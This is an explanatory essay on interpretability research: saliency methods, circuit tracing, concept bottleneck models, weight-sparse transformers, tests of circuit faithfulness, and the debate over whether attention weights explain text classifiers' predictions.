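Defenders can reply that superposition results from a scarcity of units, which a designer can change. A network with more units and far fewer connections is less likely to pack concepts together, and weight-sparse transformers are an attempt to build one. This reply seems right in principle, but it gives up on the parts that attention and capsules already provide and relies on sparse connections instead.

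### Measuring which inputs mattered

If a part's name is an unreliable guide to what it does, it makes sense to directly measure what we want to know. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, noticed that most people who use attention as an explanation want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that they are usually developers who need a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed *saliency methods* for this purpose.

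The simplest saliency method is occlusion, which reruns the network with one word blanked out at a time. If a review's positive score falls from 0.82 to 0.30 without "brilliant", that word has a saliency of 0.52. Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs by calculating how fast the output changes as each input changes. Multiplying this rate by the input estimates the input's contribution, which can be zero even when the output is sensitive to that input. For example, if the output is 5 times x and x is 0, changing x would change the output, but x contributed nothing.

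Saliency methods usually account for the whole path from an input word to the output, while an attention weight describes a single point along it. Many also take little computation, needing only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova point out the irony that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could just use the gradients. Even in translation, where people first read attention weights as alignments, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) got better word alignments from saliency than from attention weights.

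For that one purpose the argument is hard to answer. But the sceptics' own tools also need testing, because Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any particular saliency method, and the choice matters. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews experiments in which several of these methods agreed little with one another. It also describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who applied saliency methods to networks trained on randomly assigned labels. Such a network has learned nothing useful about digits, yet for an image of a 0 most of the methods still produced a sensible-looking 0. Only two of the methods passed all the checks. With occlusion, the output may change simply because a text with a word blanked out is unlike anything in the training data.

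### Taking a trained network apart

A list of important words reveals little about how a network got from the words to its answer. To find out, sceptics use post-hoc methods that look for better units than the ones the designer named. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained to rebuild the vectors inside the first one from a much larger set of units, or features, of which only a few may be active at a time. For the layer with the wheel, the window and the clock face, it would ideally find three features encoded in the two neurons. A *transcoder* is similar, but it learns to predict a block's output from its input. *Circuit tracing* replaces the original blocks with transcoders and follows how features affect one another on the way to the answer. In its original form, it treats the attention weights for the given text as fixed, so it doesn't explain how the network arrived at them.

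By 2026, researchers could use such methods to find small circuits for narrow tasks in existing language models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as choosing the right gendered pronoun or a number greater than an earlier one. They tested a circuit by ablating every unit outside it, to see whether the behaviour survived, and then the units inside it, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. These tests show that a set of units matters, but researchers still have to work out what each unit stands for.

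The more serious objection is that the circuit describes a copy of the network rather than the network itself. If a transcoder copies its block imperfectly, the circuit may leave out something the original network does, or include something it doesn't. The usual scores don't detect this because they compare a circuit with the copy it came from, so a method could score well by finding a neat circuit in a poor copy. To guard against this, Yan and colleagues compared circuits only between copies that predicted text almost equally well, with losses no more than 0.001 apart. They excluded one version of a competing method because it copied the network too poorly.

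Their own method stays closer to the original network. It approximates each weight matrix by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros, and treats the coordinates between the two as units. It matched the quality of the trained imitations with less than 1% of their data, and its circuits usually needed fewer connections. But the standard version fits the approximation to a sample of the network's activity, so it is least likely to be accurate on unusual inputs. Errors can also build up. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, they had to retrain the remaining non-zero values. On a model with 27 billion weights, they replaced a single matrix.

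Post-hoc methods still have the major advantage of working on networks people already use. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Researchers can, however, examine weight-sparse models directly, without using a copy.

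## The case for designs that restrict what a network can compute

Supporters of a third approach, which includes weight-sparse models, accept much of the sceptics' case. They agree that a network may learn to use a component for anything that lowers the error, whatever its designer called it. They conclude that designers should restrict each component to its intended use. People could then interpret the component, because the network would have no other way to produce its output.

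### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for restricting models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She was writing about decisions such as parole and medical treatment, where mistakes do serious harm. She calls a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or is a trade secret. People often try to make a black box acceptable by building a second, simpler model that imitates it and presenting that as the explanation. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it may not know whether their case is one of those.

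An explanation can match a model's predictions closely and still be wrong about how the model makes them. For example, a black box might use age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so an imitation that uses race could match most of the predictions, but it would be wrong to conclude that the black box uses race. Rudin believes journalists at ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use for bail and parole. She also shows two almost identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Like attention weights on an image, a heat map shows which region the network used but not how the network used it.

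Rudin wants models that are "constrained in model form", with the constraint chosen for the field. For example, a model might use only a few variables, or its prediction might only rise as a certain variable rises. She calls it a myth that such models have to be less accurate. An algorithm called CORELS learned three rules from data on Broward County, Florida, that were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

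This comparison is limited evidence about neural networks because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her experience with New York's electrical grid is more relevant. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%, while being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. She also argues that readable models are likely to exist because many different models usually fit a finite data set almost equally well, and a large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one.

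Rudin mostly worked with tables from criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, and her claim is strongest for such data because the columns already mean something. Someone has chosen variables such as "number of prior offences", whereas a network that receives pixels has to construct its own. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that interpretability is harder to define for them. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

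### Offering a structure and enforcing one

Attention gives a network a place to represent the importance of each word, and capsule routing gives it a place to represent the parent of each part. But the network can use these places for something else and still produce correct outputs. To enforce the intended use, the designer has to restrict the network so that it can't compute its outputs any other way.

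Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare several ways of adding medical concepts to a network that grades arthritis from X-rays of the knee. A designer could train the network to report bone spurs as an extra output. Changing that output would not affect the grade, because the network doesn't use it to calculate the grade. Or the designer could feed the bone-spur score into the final layers together with the image. Changing the score would then affect the grade, but the network could still detect the spur from the image and ignore the correction. Koh and colleagues' own design has neither problem. One part, g, turns the image x into concept scores, and another part, f, turns the scores into the grade:

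ŷ = f(g(x))

The part f receives only the named scores, not the image, so two X-rays with the same scores must get the same grade, however different they look. Suppose there are twelve scores and f is a weighted sum. If bone spurs score 0.9 with a weight of 2, narrowing of the joint scores 0.5 with a weight of 3, and the other ten score zero, the grade is 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can set its score to zero, which lowers the grade to 1.5.

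*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, proposes that a design is intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. Meeting this test seems necessary but not sufficient, since the attention weights of a one-layer text classifier can pass it. Those weights determine how the classifier combines its vectors but don't limit what the vectors contain. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) hides this difference by listing both attention modules and layers that compare inputs with stored examples as ways to build transparency into an architecture.

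Wiegreffe and Pinter tested attention weights with a network that processes each word separately, so each vector it weights holds information about only one word. Using the weights from their recurrent classifier, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 on film reviews, compared with 0.902 for the classifier itself, so the restriction did not reduce performance there. But the recurrent classifier had read the whole review to produce those weights, which means the hard part of the calculation still happened in that classifier.

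### Two ways around a bottleneck

The wiring of a concept bottleneck guarantees that the output depends only on the concept scores, but not that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. Only the training objective encourages that match. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes constraints in the training objective, which training can trade off against other goals, from constraints in the architecture, which it cannot break.

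A score can therefore carry information beyond the concept it is named after. Twelve yes-or-no scores would have 4,096 combinations, but if f can distinguish 100 levels of each score, there are 10²⁴. A radiologist would read both 0.90 and 0.93 as "bone spur present", but f might use the difference as a sign of the patient's age. Researchers call this *leakage*, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes concept bottlenecks as prone to it.

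The room for leakage depends partly on how the network is trained. Koh and colleagues trained some networks in two stages, with f learning from the true concept labels. They trained others jointly, minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error, where a small λ lets the scores change in ways that reduce the task error. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 named attributes, the separately trained network misclassified 24.0% and the jointly trained one 19.9%. Koh and colleagues note that joint training may modify the concepts to improve performance on the task. The jointly trained network still predicted the attributes slightly better, with 3.1% wrong against 3.4%, but this error rate doesn't measure extra information in scores that are right.

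The network can also respect the bottleneck completely and still do the difficult computation before it. In the bird network, f is a single layer of weights, but g is Inception-v3, an ordinary deep convolutional network. A person can learn that the network chose a species because of a high score for black wings, but not how it arrived at that score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc methods to g and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This matters less if the user can check the concept herself. A radiologist can look for the bone spur, but she could not check an unnamed entry in a vector.

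### Four kinds of restriction

Named concepts are one of several restrictions in use. The table compares four of them.

| Restriction | What the network cannot do | What becomes easier to read | What remains unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | Use anything except the concept scores to produce its output | Which concepts decided the output | How the network detects each concept |
| Stored examples | Count evidence for a class unless it resembles a stored example | Which part of the input matched which example | What counts as a resemblance |
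| Few connections | Link each unit to thousands of others | Where a unit's input comes from and where its output goes | What each unit represents |
| Few active units | Use most of its units for any one input | Which units took part in an output | Whether a unit has other meanings for other inputs |

Rudin's example of a restricted image network, which she developed with Chen, Li and others, compares photographs with stored examples called *prototypes*. During training, the network selects parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Rudin stresses that the network actually uses these similarities to compute its answer, and she reports that such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A person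 can compare the bird's head in the new photograph with the one in the prototype, but may not be able to tell whether the network matched them on colour, shape or background.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections of small language models trained on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in their sparsest models. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the aim was to give each neuron a few dozen connections instead of thousands. The limit discourages spreading a concept over many units, because a neuron that uses the whole concept needs 50 connections if it occupies 50 units but only one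 if it occupies a single unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the remaining weights individually.

Gao and colleagues also limited how many units could be active. Wherever they applied this limit, they kept the largest quarter of the values and set the rest to zero. That leaves 512 of 2,048 units active, still far too many to read one at a time, so the limit on connections probably contributes more to readability. They found that a moderate limit on activity helped, but a strict one worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

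The designers deliberately left one component dense, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each simply represents how readily one token follows another. Without the table, the model would have to use scarce connections to memorise common pairs. The designers openly moved this complexity out of the restricted part of the model and into a table that people can still read.

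### What the restrictions cost

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues, against Rudin, that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many interesting problems. It cites Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's proposed rule partly answers this, because it would forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Researchers still disagree about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off contentious, while *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) states that inherently interpretable models often lose some accuracy.

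Koh and colleagues' results suggest that the accuracy of a concept bottleneck depends heavily on how well the concepts fit the task. On X-rays, their best bottlenecks had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 on the arthritis grade, slightly better than the 0.441 of a standard network. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so restricting the network to them should lose very little accuracy. On birds, every bottleneck did worse than the standard network, which misclassified 17.5% of images. For language models, Gao and colleagues found that removing more connections made the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights had simpler circuits and better predictions, but it remained difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of such weights while keeping the models interpretable.

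Restricted models also take more work to build. A concept bottleneck needs concept labels for its training images, and finding the best short list of rules can be computationally hard. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model, and that CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Her reply doesn't address weight-sparse transformers, whose main drawback is the extra computation they need. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect anyone to train a leading model with their method. They suggest studying smaller sparse models for patterns that may also occur in large ones, or training a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow but important behaviour such as deception. The second option again raises the sceptics' worry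 about explaining a copy instead of the original model.

Another objection is that human concepts may leave out something the task needs. One remedy is a side channel that lets other information reach the output. "Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models" still counts such designs as intrinsically interpretable but acknowledges that they give up some structural fidelity for capability. With a side channel, the radiologist in the X-ray example could no longer be sure that two images with the same twelve scores would get the same grade. A related objection is that black boxes find hidden patterns. Rudin replies that an interpretable model might find the same patterns if its form is flexible enough. This is plausible for tabular data, but someone still has to find such a form for images or language.

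Critics and supporters also disagree on what counts as interpretable. According to *No silver bullet*, the term has no rigorous definition, and even the models people call interpretable need explaining. Rudin agrees that no single definition fits every field, but for structured data she suggests sparsity as a guide, because people can handle only about seven things at once. Her three rules are well within that limit, but the last layer of Koh and colleagues' bird network has 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of 112 attributes with 200 species.

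With sparse connections, researchers don't have to choose concepts in advance, but they then have to work out what the units represent. In the harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They think wider models might solve this. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no limit on connections would make those models easy to understand.

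## How to test whether a part of a network explains its output

Restricted designs need testing as much as attention and capsules do. Responding to Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it with the same tests used for post-hoc methods.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject asking people to judge whether an explanation matches a network's computation, because anyone who could tell would already understand the network. They also reject measuring whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could tell when to trust the network, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the network reached its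 answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want tests that don't depend on the correct answers, since a faithful explanation has to cover the network's mistakes too. They expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because an explanation always leaves something out, so they want researchers to stop rejecting explanations because of a single counterexample. Researchers should instead measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, in their view.

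### Comparing one measure with another

Agreement tests are the easiest to run. A researcher ranks the words of a review by attention weight, ranks them again by gradient or by occlusion, and calculates how well the rankings match.

The result is reliable only if the second ranking is accurate. Chaszczewicz points out that agreement tests assume one of the methods is nearly ideal, which nobody has shown. Suppose a network calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "excellent", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives each an importance of zero. Attention weights of 0.5 on each word would describe the network better, but they would fail the test because they disagree with occlusion.

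Deleting one word at a time works only if the words contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg list among those behind faithfulness tests. Deleting several words together relaxes this assumption. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, measure the fraction of words they must delete before the network changes its decision. This fraction should be small if the explanation ranks the words well by importance.

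Researchers also compare explanations across networks, but two networks with the same outputs may compute them differently. For example, one program could calculate x² − 1 by squaring x and subtracting 1, and another by multiplying x − 1 by x + 1. Their outputs always match, but a faithful explanation of each would differ. So it seems too strong to assume that two models with the same predictions must use the same reasoning, and that a method which explains them differently must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this common assumption.

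### Removing a part, or everything else

Intervention tests give stronger evidence because the researcher changes the network and observes how the output changes. A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if ablating it makes the behaviour worse, and *sufficient* if the behaviour remains when the researcher ablates everything else.

The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. In the whole network, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. With the heads outside the circuit ablated, the difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original.

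Later work often corrects for what remains when everything is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the formula

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the measure of performance, M the whole network, C the circuit alone and ∅ the network with every part ablated. If these score 4, 3.4 and 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. The ideal is 1, and a higher score is no better. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 on one type of ambiguous sentence. As *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains, a score above 1 arises when the parts outside the circuit mostly work against the answer. Such a circuit leaves out something the network does, just as a circuit with a low score does.

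Necessity tests can miss parts that have substitutes. When the researchers ablated all three heads that copy the right name into the answer, the difference between the scores fell by only 5% because other heads took over. "Sparse Transformer" found a similar pattern in sixteen circuits, each with 20 neurons and each predicting the next word of one short text. Fourteen had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the right word at least fivefold in only eleven cases.

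"Interpretability in the Wild" adds a test of *completeness* to look for missing substitutes. The researchers ablate the same heads in the circuit and in the whole network, and check that both get worse by the same amount. If the network has a spare copy that the circuit lacks, only the circuit will fail. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, with no serious difference between the two. It failed when the researchers searched for the worst choice of heads, which gave differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect the circuit was meant to explain.

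### What to put in place of the removed part

The next layer still needs an input after an ablation, so the researcher has to choose a replacement value. Suppose a unit has the value 6 when a sentence mentions a man and 4 when it mentions a woman. The next layer subtracts 5, and the network writes "he" if the result is positive and "she" if it is negative. For a sentence about a man, the three usual replacements have different effects:

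| Replacement | New value | After subtracting 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | "he" |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | "she", more strongly than for any real sentence |
| Mean over all sentences | 5 | 0 | Undecided |
| Resampled from a sentence about a woman | 4 | −1 | "she" |

Zero ablation removes everything the unit contributed, including the constant part that the next layer depends on, and it can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies between sentences. But no real sentence gives the mean value of 5, and the effect of resampling depends on which sentence the replacement value comes from. If that sentence also mentioned a man, the unit would stay at 6 and seem to do nothing.

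These choices can decide whether a circuit passes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit from GPT-2 Small and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. The score depended on the replacement value, whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, and whether they did so at every word. The order of averaging also changed the score. For example, if the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the whole network, and by 2 on both in the circuit, dividing the circuit's average lead by the network's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Dividing the leads for each prompt first and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%.

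Miller and his co-authors conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They examined a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with identical information, so the connection can be left out. Which result is right depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. This argument doesn't justify the differences in score caused by the order of averaging, because that order doesn't change the task.

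Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a language model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a few heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whichever replacement the researchers used. A result is more convincing if it holds under several replacements than if it was tested with only one.

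### A circuit that passes because two nodes cancel

A circuit can also pass under all three replacements and still be wrong. For example, a network might rate a film review as positive when the values of four nodes add up to more than zero. Node A is the number of words of praise, and node B is minus the number of complaints. Node C is 3 times the number of exclamation marks, and node D is −3 times the number of words in capitals.

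A researcher proposes that A and B are the circuit. She tests this proposal on three reviews, each of which happens to have as many exclamation marks as words in capitals.

| Review | A | B | C | D | Whole network | Only A and B | Only C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 6 | −6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Setting C and D to zero leaves every total unchanged, so A and B look sufficient. Setting A and B to zero reduces every total to 0, so they look necessary. Mean ablation gives the same result, because the averages of C and D, 3 and −3, cancel. Resampling does too if she takes both values from the same review, where they also cancel. The completeness test doesn't help, because it ablates only parts of the circuit, and C and D still cancel each other when A or B is ablated.

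Ablating C alone reveals the error, because the first review's total drops from 2 to −4 and its classification changes from positive to negative. Taking the replacements from different reviews also works. With C from review 3 and D from review 2, the first total becomes 3 − 1 + 0 − 3 = −1. A new input can reveal the same error. For a review with one word of praise, two complaints, two exclamation marks and no capitals, the network's total is 1 − 2 + 6 = 5, while the circuit's is −1 because it leaves out punctuation.

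Researchers should therefore ablate the parts outside a circuit separately and in various combinations, as well as all together. A real network has too many combinations to test them all (about 3 × 10³⁵ for the 118 heads outside the circuit in GPT-2 Small), so researchers have to sample them or search for the most damaging ones.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which the cancelling nodes are inside the circuit. Its toy network combines yes-or-no values with XOR, which returns 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match. The whole network always outputs x₂. A circuit with one node for x₂ and two for x₁ also outputs x₂, because x₁ XOR x₁ is 0. Removing any one of the three nodes changes the output, so each looks necessary, but removing both copies of x₁ together leaves the output unchanged.

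Hadad and her co-authors also replace sampling with proof, using verification software to check a circuit against every replacement value that a continuous range of inputs could produce. In the film-review network, this would expose C and D if the range included reviews with unequal counts. On the vision networks they tested, tiny changes broke circuits that had passed with sampled values. The checks can require a lot of computation because the search for a small circuit repeats them many times.

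*Causal scrubbing* also tests the meaning that an explanation gives to each part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes replacing a part's activity with its activity on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If node A counts only words of praise, replacing its value with its value on any other review with the same number of those words should leave the output unchanged. Gao and colleagues found that even one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and they acknowledge that their circuits in weight-sparse transformers are "by no means maximally faithful".

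### Testing names and predictions

In a *unit test*, researchers check whether a neuron, head or capsule responds to the concept it is named after and to nothing else. To test a capsule called "nose", they would need pictures of noses at many angles and pictures of eyes, mouths and buttons.

"Interpretability in the Wild" used this kind of test on the heads it describes as copying names. When the researchers calculated what each head would output if it gave all its attention to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring next words in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads can copy names. However, such a test covers only the concepts that researchers think to try, and an ablation is needed to show that the network uses the part being tested.

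Prediction tests are more demanding because the explanation has to hold for inputs that weren't used to find it. If the proposed circuit is right, GPT-2 Small rules out "John" because the name has already appeared twice, so repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The researchers tested this by adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day." The network then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

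Another test is whether a circuit predicts the network's ordinary mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits for the same task in GPT-2 Small choose the same name as the whole network. Under mean ablation, the circuits agreed with the network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. The usual scores hide this difference because errors are rare. For example, one of the test sets had 225 errors in 26,000 prompts.

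Some disagreement on errors is to be expected, because a network often makes mistakes when two answers have nearly equal scores, and a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can then change which answer scores higher. Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally close scores. The difference in agreement narrowed in several other tasks but persisted for every circuit on this one. When they restored omitted heads at 63 positions, the 2022 circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors instead of 14.2%, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore explains the network's correct answers fairly well but its errors poorly.

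### What to compare a result with

Most of these scores mean little without a comparison. For attention, the simplest comparison is with a network that gives every word equal weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded data sets on which learned attention did not significantly beat this baseline, because weights that a network doesn't need can hardly explain its success.

Researchers compare a circuit with random sets of parts, because ablating enough of any network will damage it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. But a circuit can pass this test without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. Ablating a circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks usually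 hurt its task more than ablating a random set of the same size and type. With their main search method, though, ablating the circuit for a different task hurt almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits consisted largely of parts that every task needs.

When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, the difference rose to 29.4 points, so these circuits were specific to their tasks, but they varied between examples of the same task. For a typical task, neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only 3.9% of the circuit for a single example, compared with 88.6% for the circuits of heads and blocks. The larger parts could show what the network generally relies on, and the neurons could show what it used for one input, but neither gave a stable account of how it performs a particular task.

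Training starts from random weights, so a structure found in one network may be an accident. Repeating the training with several random seeds guards against this, if the comparison between networks is sound. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs, with three seeds for each level of sparsity. The circuits in a dense network and a sparse one seemed to share many of their ten most important attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. If only three heads stand out in each network and a fixed rule fills the other seven places from tied heads, the rule can pick the same seven unimportant heads in both.

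Repeating an analysis on an untrained network shows how much of the result comes from the architecture or the method of analysis. Besides their test with random labels, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, and several saliency methods again produced nearly the same pictures. Chaszczewicz cites a later caution that this doesn't prove the methods ignore the weights in general. For some tasks, the architecture alone may produce a sensible-looking picture.

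Researchers can test a method of searching for circuits by giving it a meaningless task, such as writing "seven" after a man's name and "blue" after a woman's. The trained network doesn't do this, so if the search finds a small circuit that does, it has created the behaviour by choosing what to ablate. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a statistical version of this control, which exchanges the labels within pairs of examples and repeats the entire search. A real circuit should do better than the circuits found with exchanged labels. Passing this control doesn't establish that the circuit is the only one, or that people have named its parts correctly.

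To show that a design makes a network more interpretable, researchers also need to run the same tests on an ordinary network with the same training data and accuracy. The accuracy has to match because a less capable network may be easier to explain whatever its architecture. If a sparse network gets 85% of answers right and a dense one gets 95%, the sparse network's circuits may be smaller only because it never learned to handle the harder cases.

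## Whether attention weights explain the predictions of text classifiers

In 2019, several groups of researchers ran tests of this kind on text classifiers with attention and drew opposite conclusions. They mostly studied a simple design in which a recurrent network (the encoder) reads the text, one attention layer takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text gets a single set of weights, and only the final layer comes after the attention layer, so attention should be about as easy to interpret here as in any model. The results don't automatically apply to transformers, which have many layers of attention.

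Jain and Wallace started the dispute. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and different weights should produce different predictions. They checked both conditions on seven classification tasks, using film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, news articles, and hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. They also tested models that answer questions and models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

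### Agreement with other measures of importance

For the first condition, Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance by its gradient, with the attention weights held fixed, and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word.

They used Kendall's τ to compare the resulting rankings with the ranking by attention weight. τ is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if attention ranks four words as "waste", "boring", "film", "the", and the gradient ranks them as "boring", "waste", "the", "film", the rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so τ is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

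Jain and Wallace repeated the gradient comparison with an encoder that processes each word separately. The table shows the average correlations for six of the tasks. It gives the averages for both classes where they differ.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, separate words | Deletion, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 0.30 and 0.31 |
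| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08 and 0.13 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 0.05 and 0.14 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 36 | 0.42 and 0.35 | 0.77 and 0.75 | 0.35 and 0.32 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 1,858 | 0.47 and 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.44 and 0.38 |
| Type of anemia in hospital records | 2,188 | 0.42 and 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42 and 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

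If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means the two rankings order about 68% of word pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.65 means about 82%. On 20 Newsgroups, the recurrent classifier's τ of about 0.1 corresponds to 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The attention layer works the same way with both encoders, so the mixing of words before attention probably causes the difference. Jain and Wallace suspected this too.

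A weakness of this test is that τ counts every pair of words equally. A long review has many words that hardly matter, and their order in either ranking may be close to random. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but replied that such noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and deletion. Yet these two measures usually agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The higher correlations for separate words are also hard to explain by noise alone. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention correctly picks out the few most important words.

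Wiegreffe and Pinter found these correlation results convincing, though they disputed much of the rest of Jain and Wallace's paper. The results show that a recurrent classifier's attention is a poor substitute for a gradient. They don't show which of the two is wrong, and Jain and Wallace did not claim that gradients or deletion gave a word's true importance.

### Erasing attention weights

An attention weight might indicate how much the vector at a position matters to the prediction, even if it doesn't indicate how much the word there matters. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this weaker claim. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final layer. For example, erasing the first of the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero, giving the final layer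 an input unlike those it was trained on. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews into five or ten ratings.

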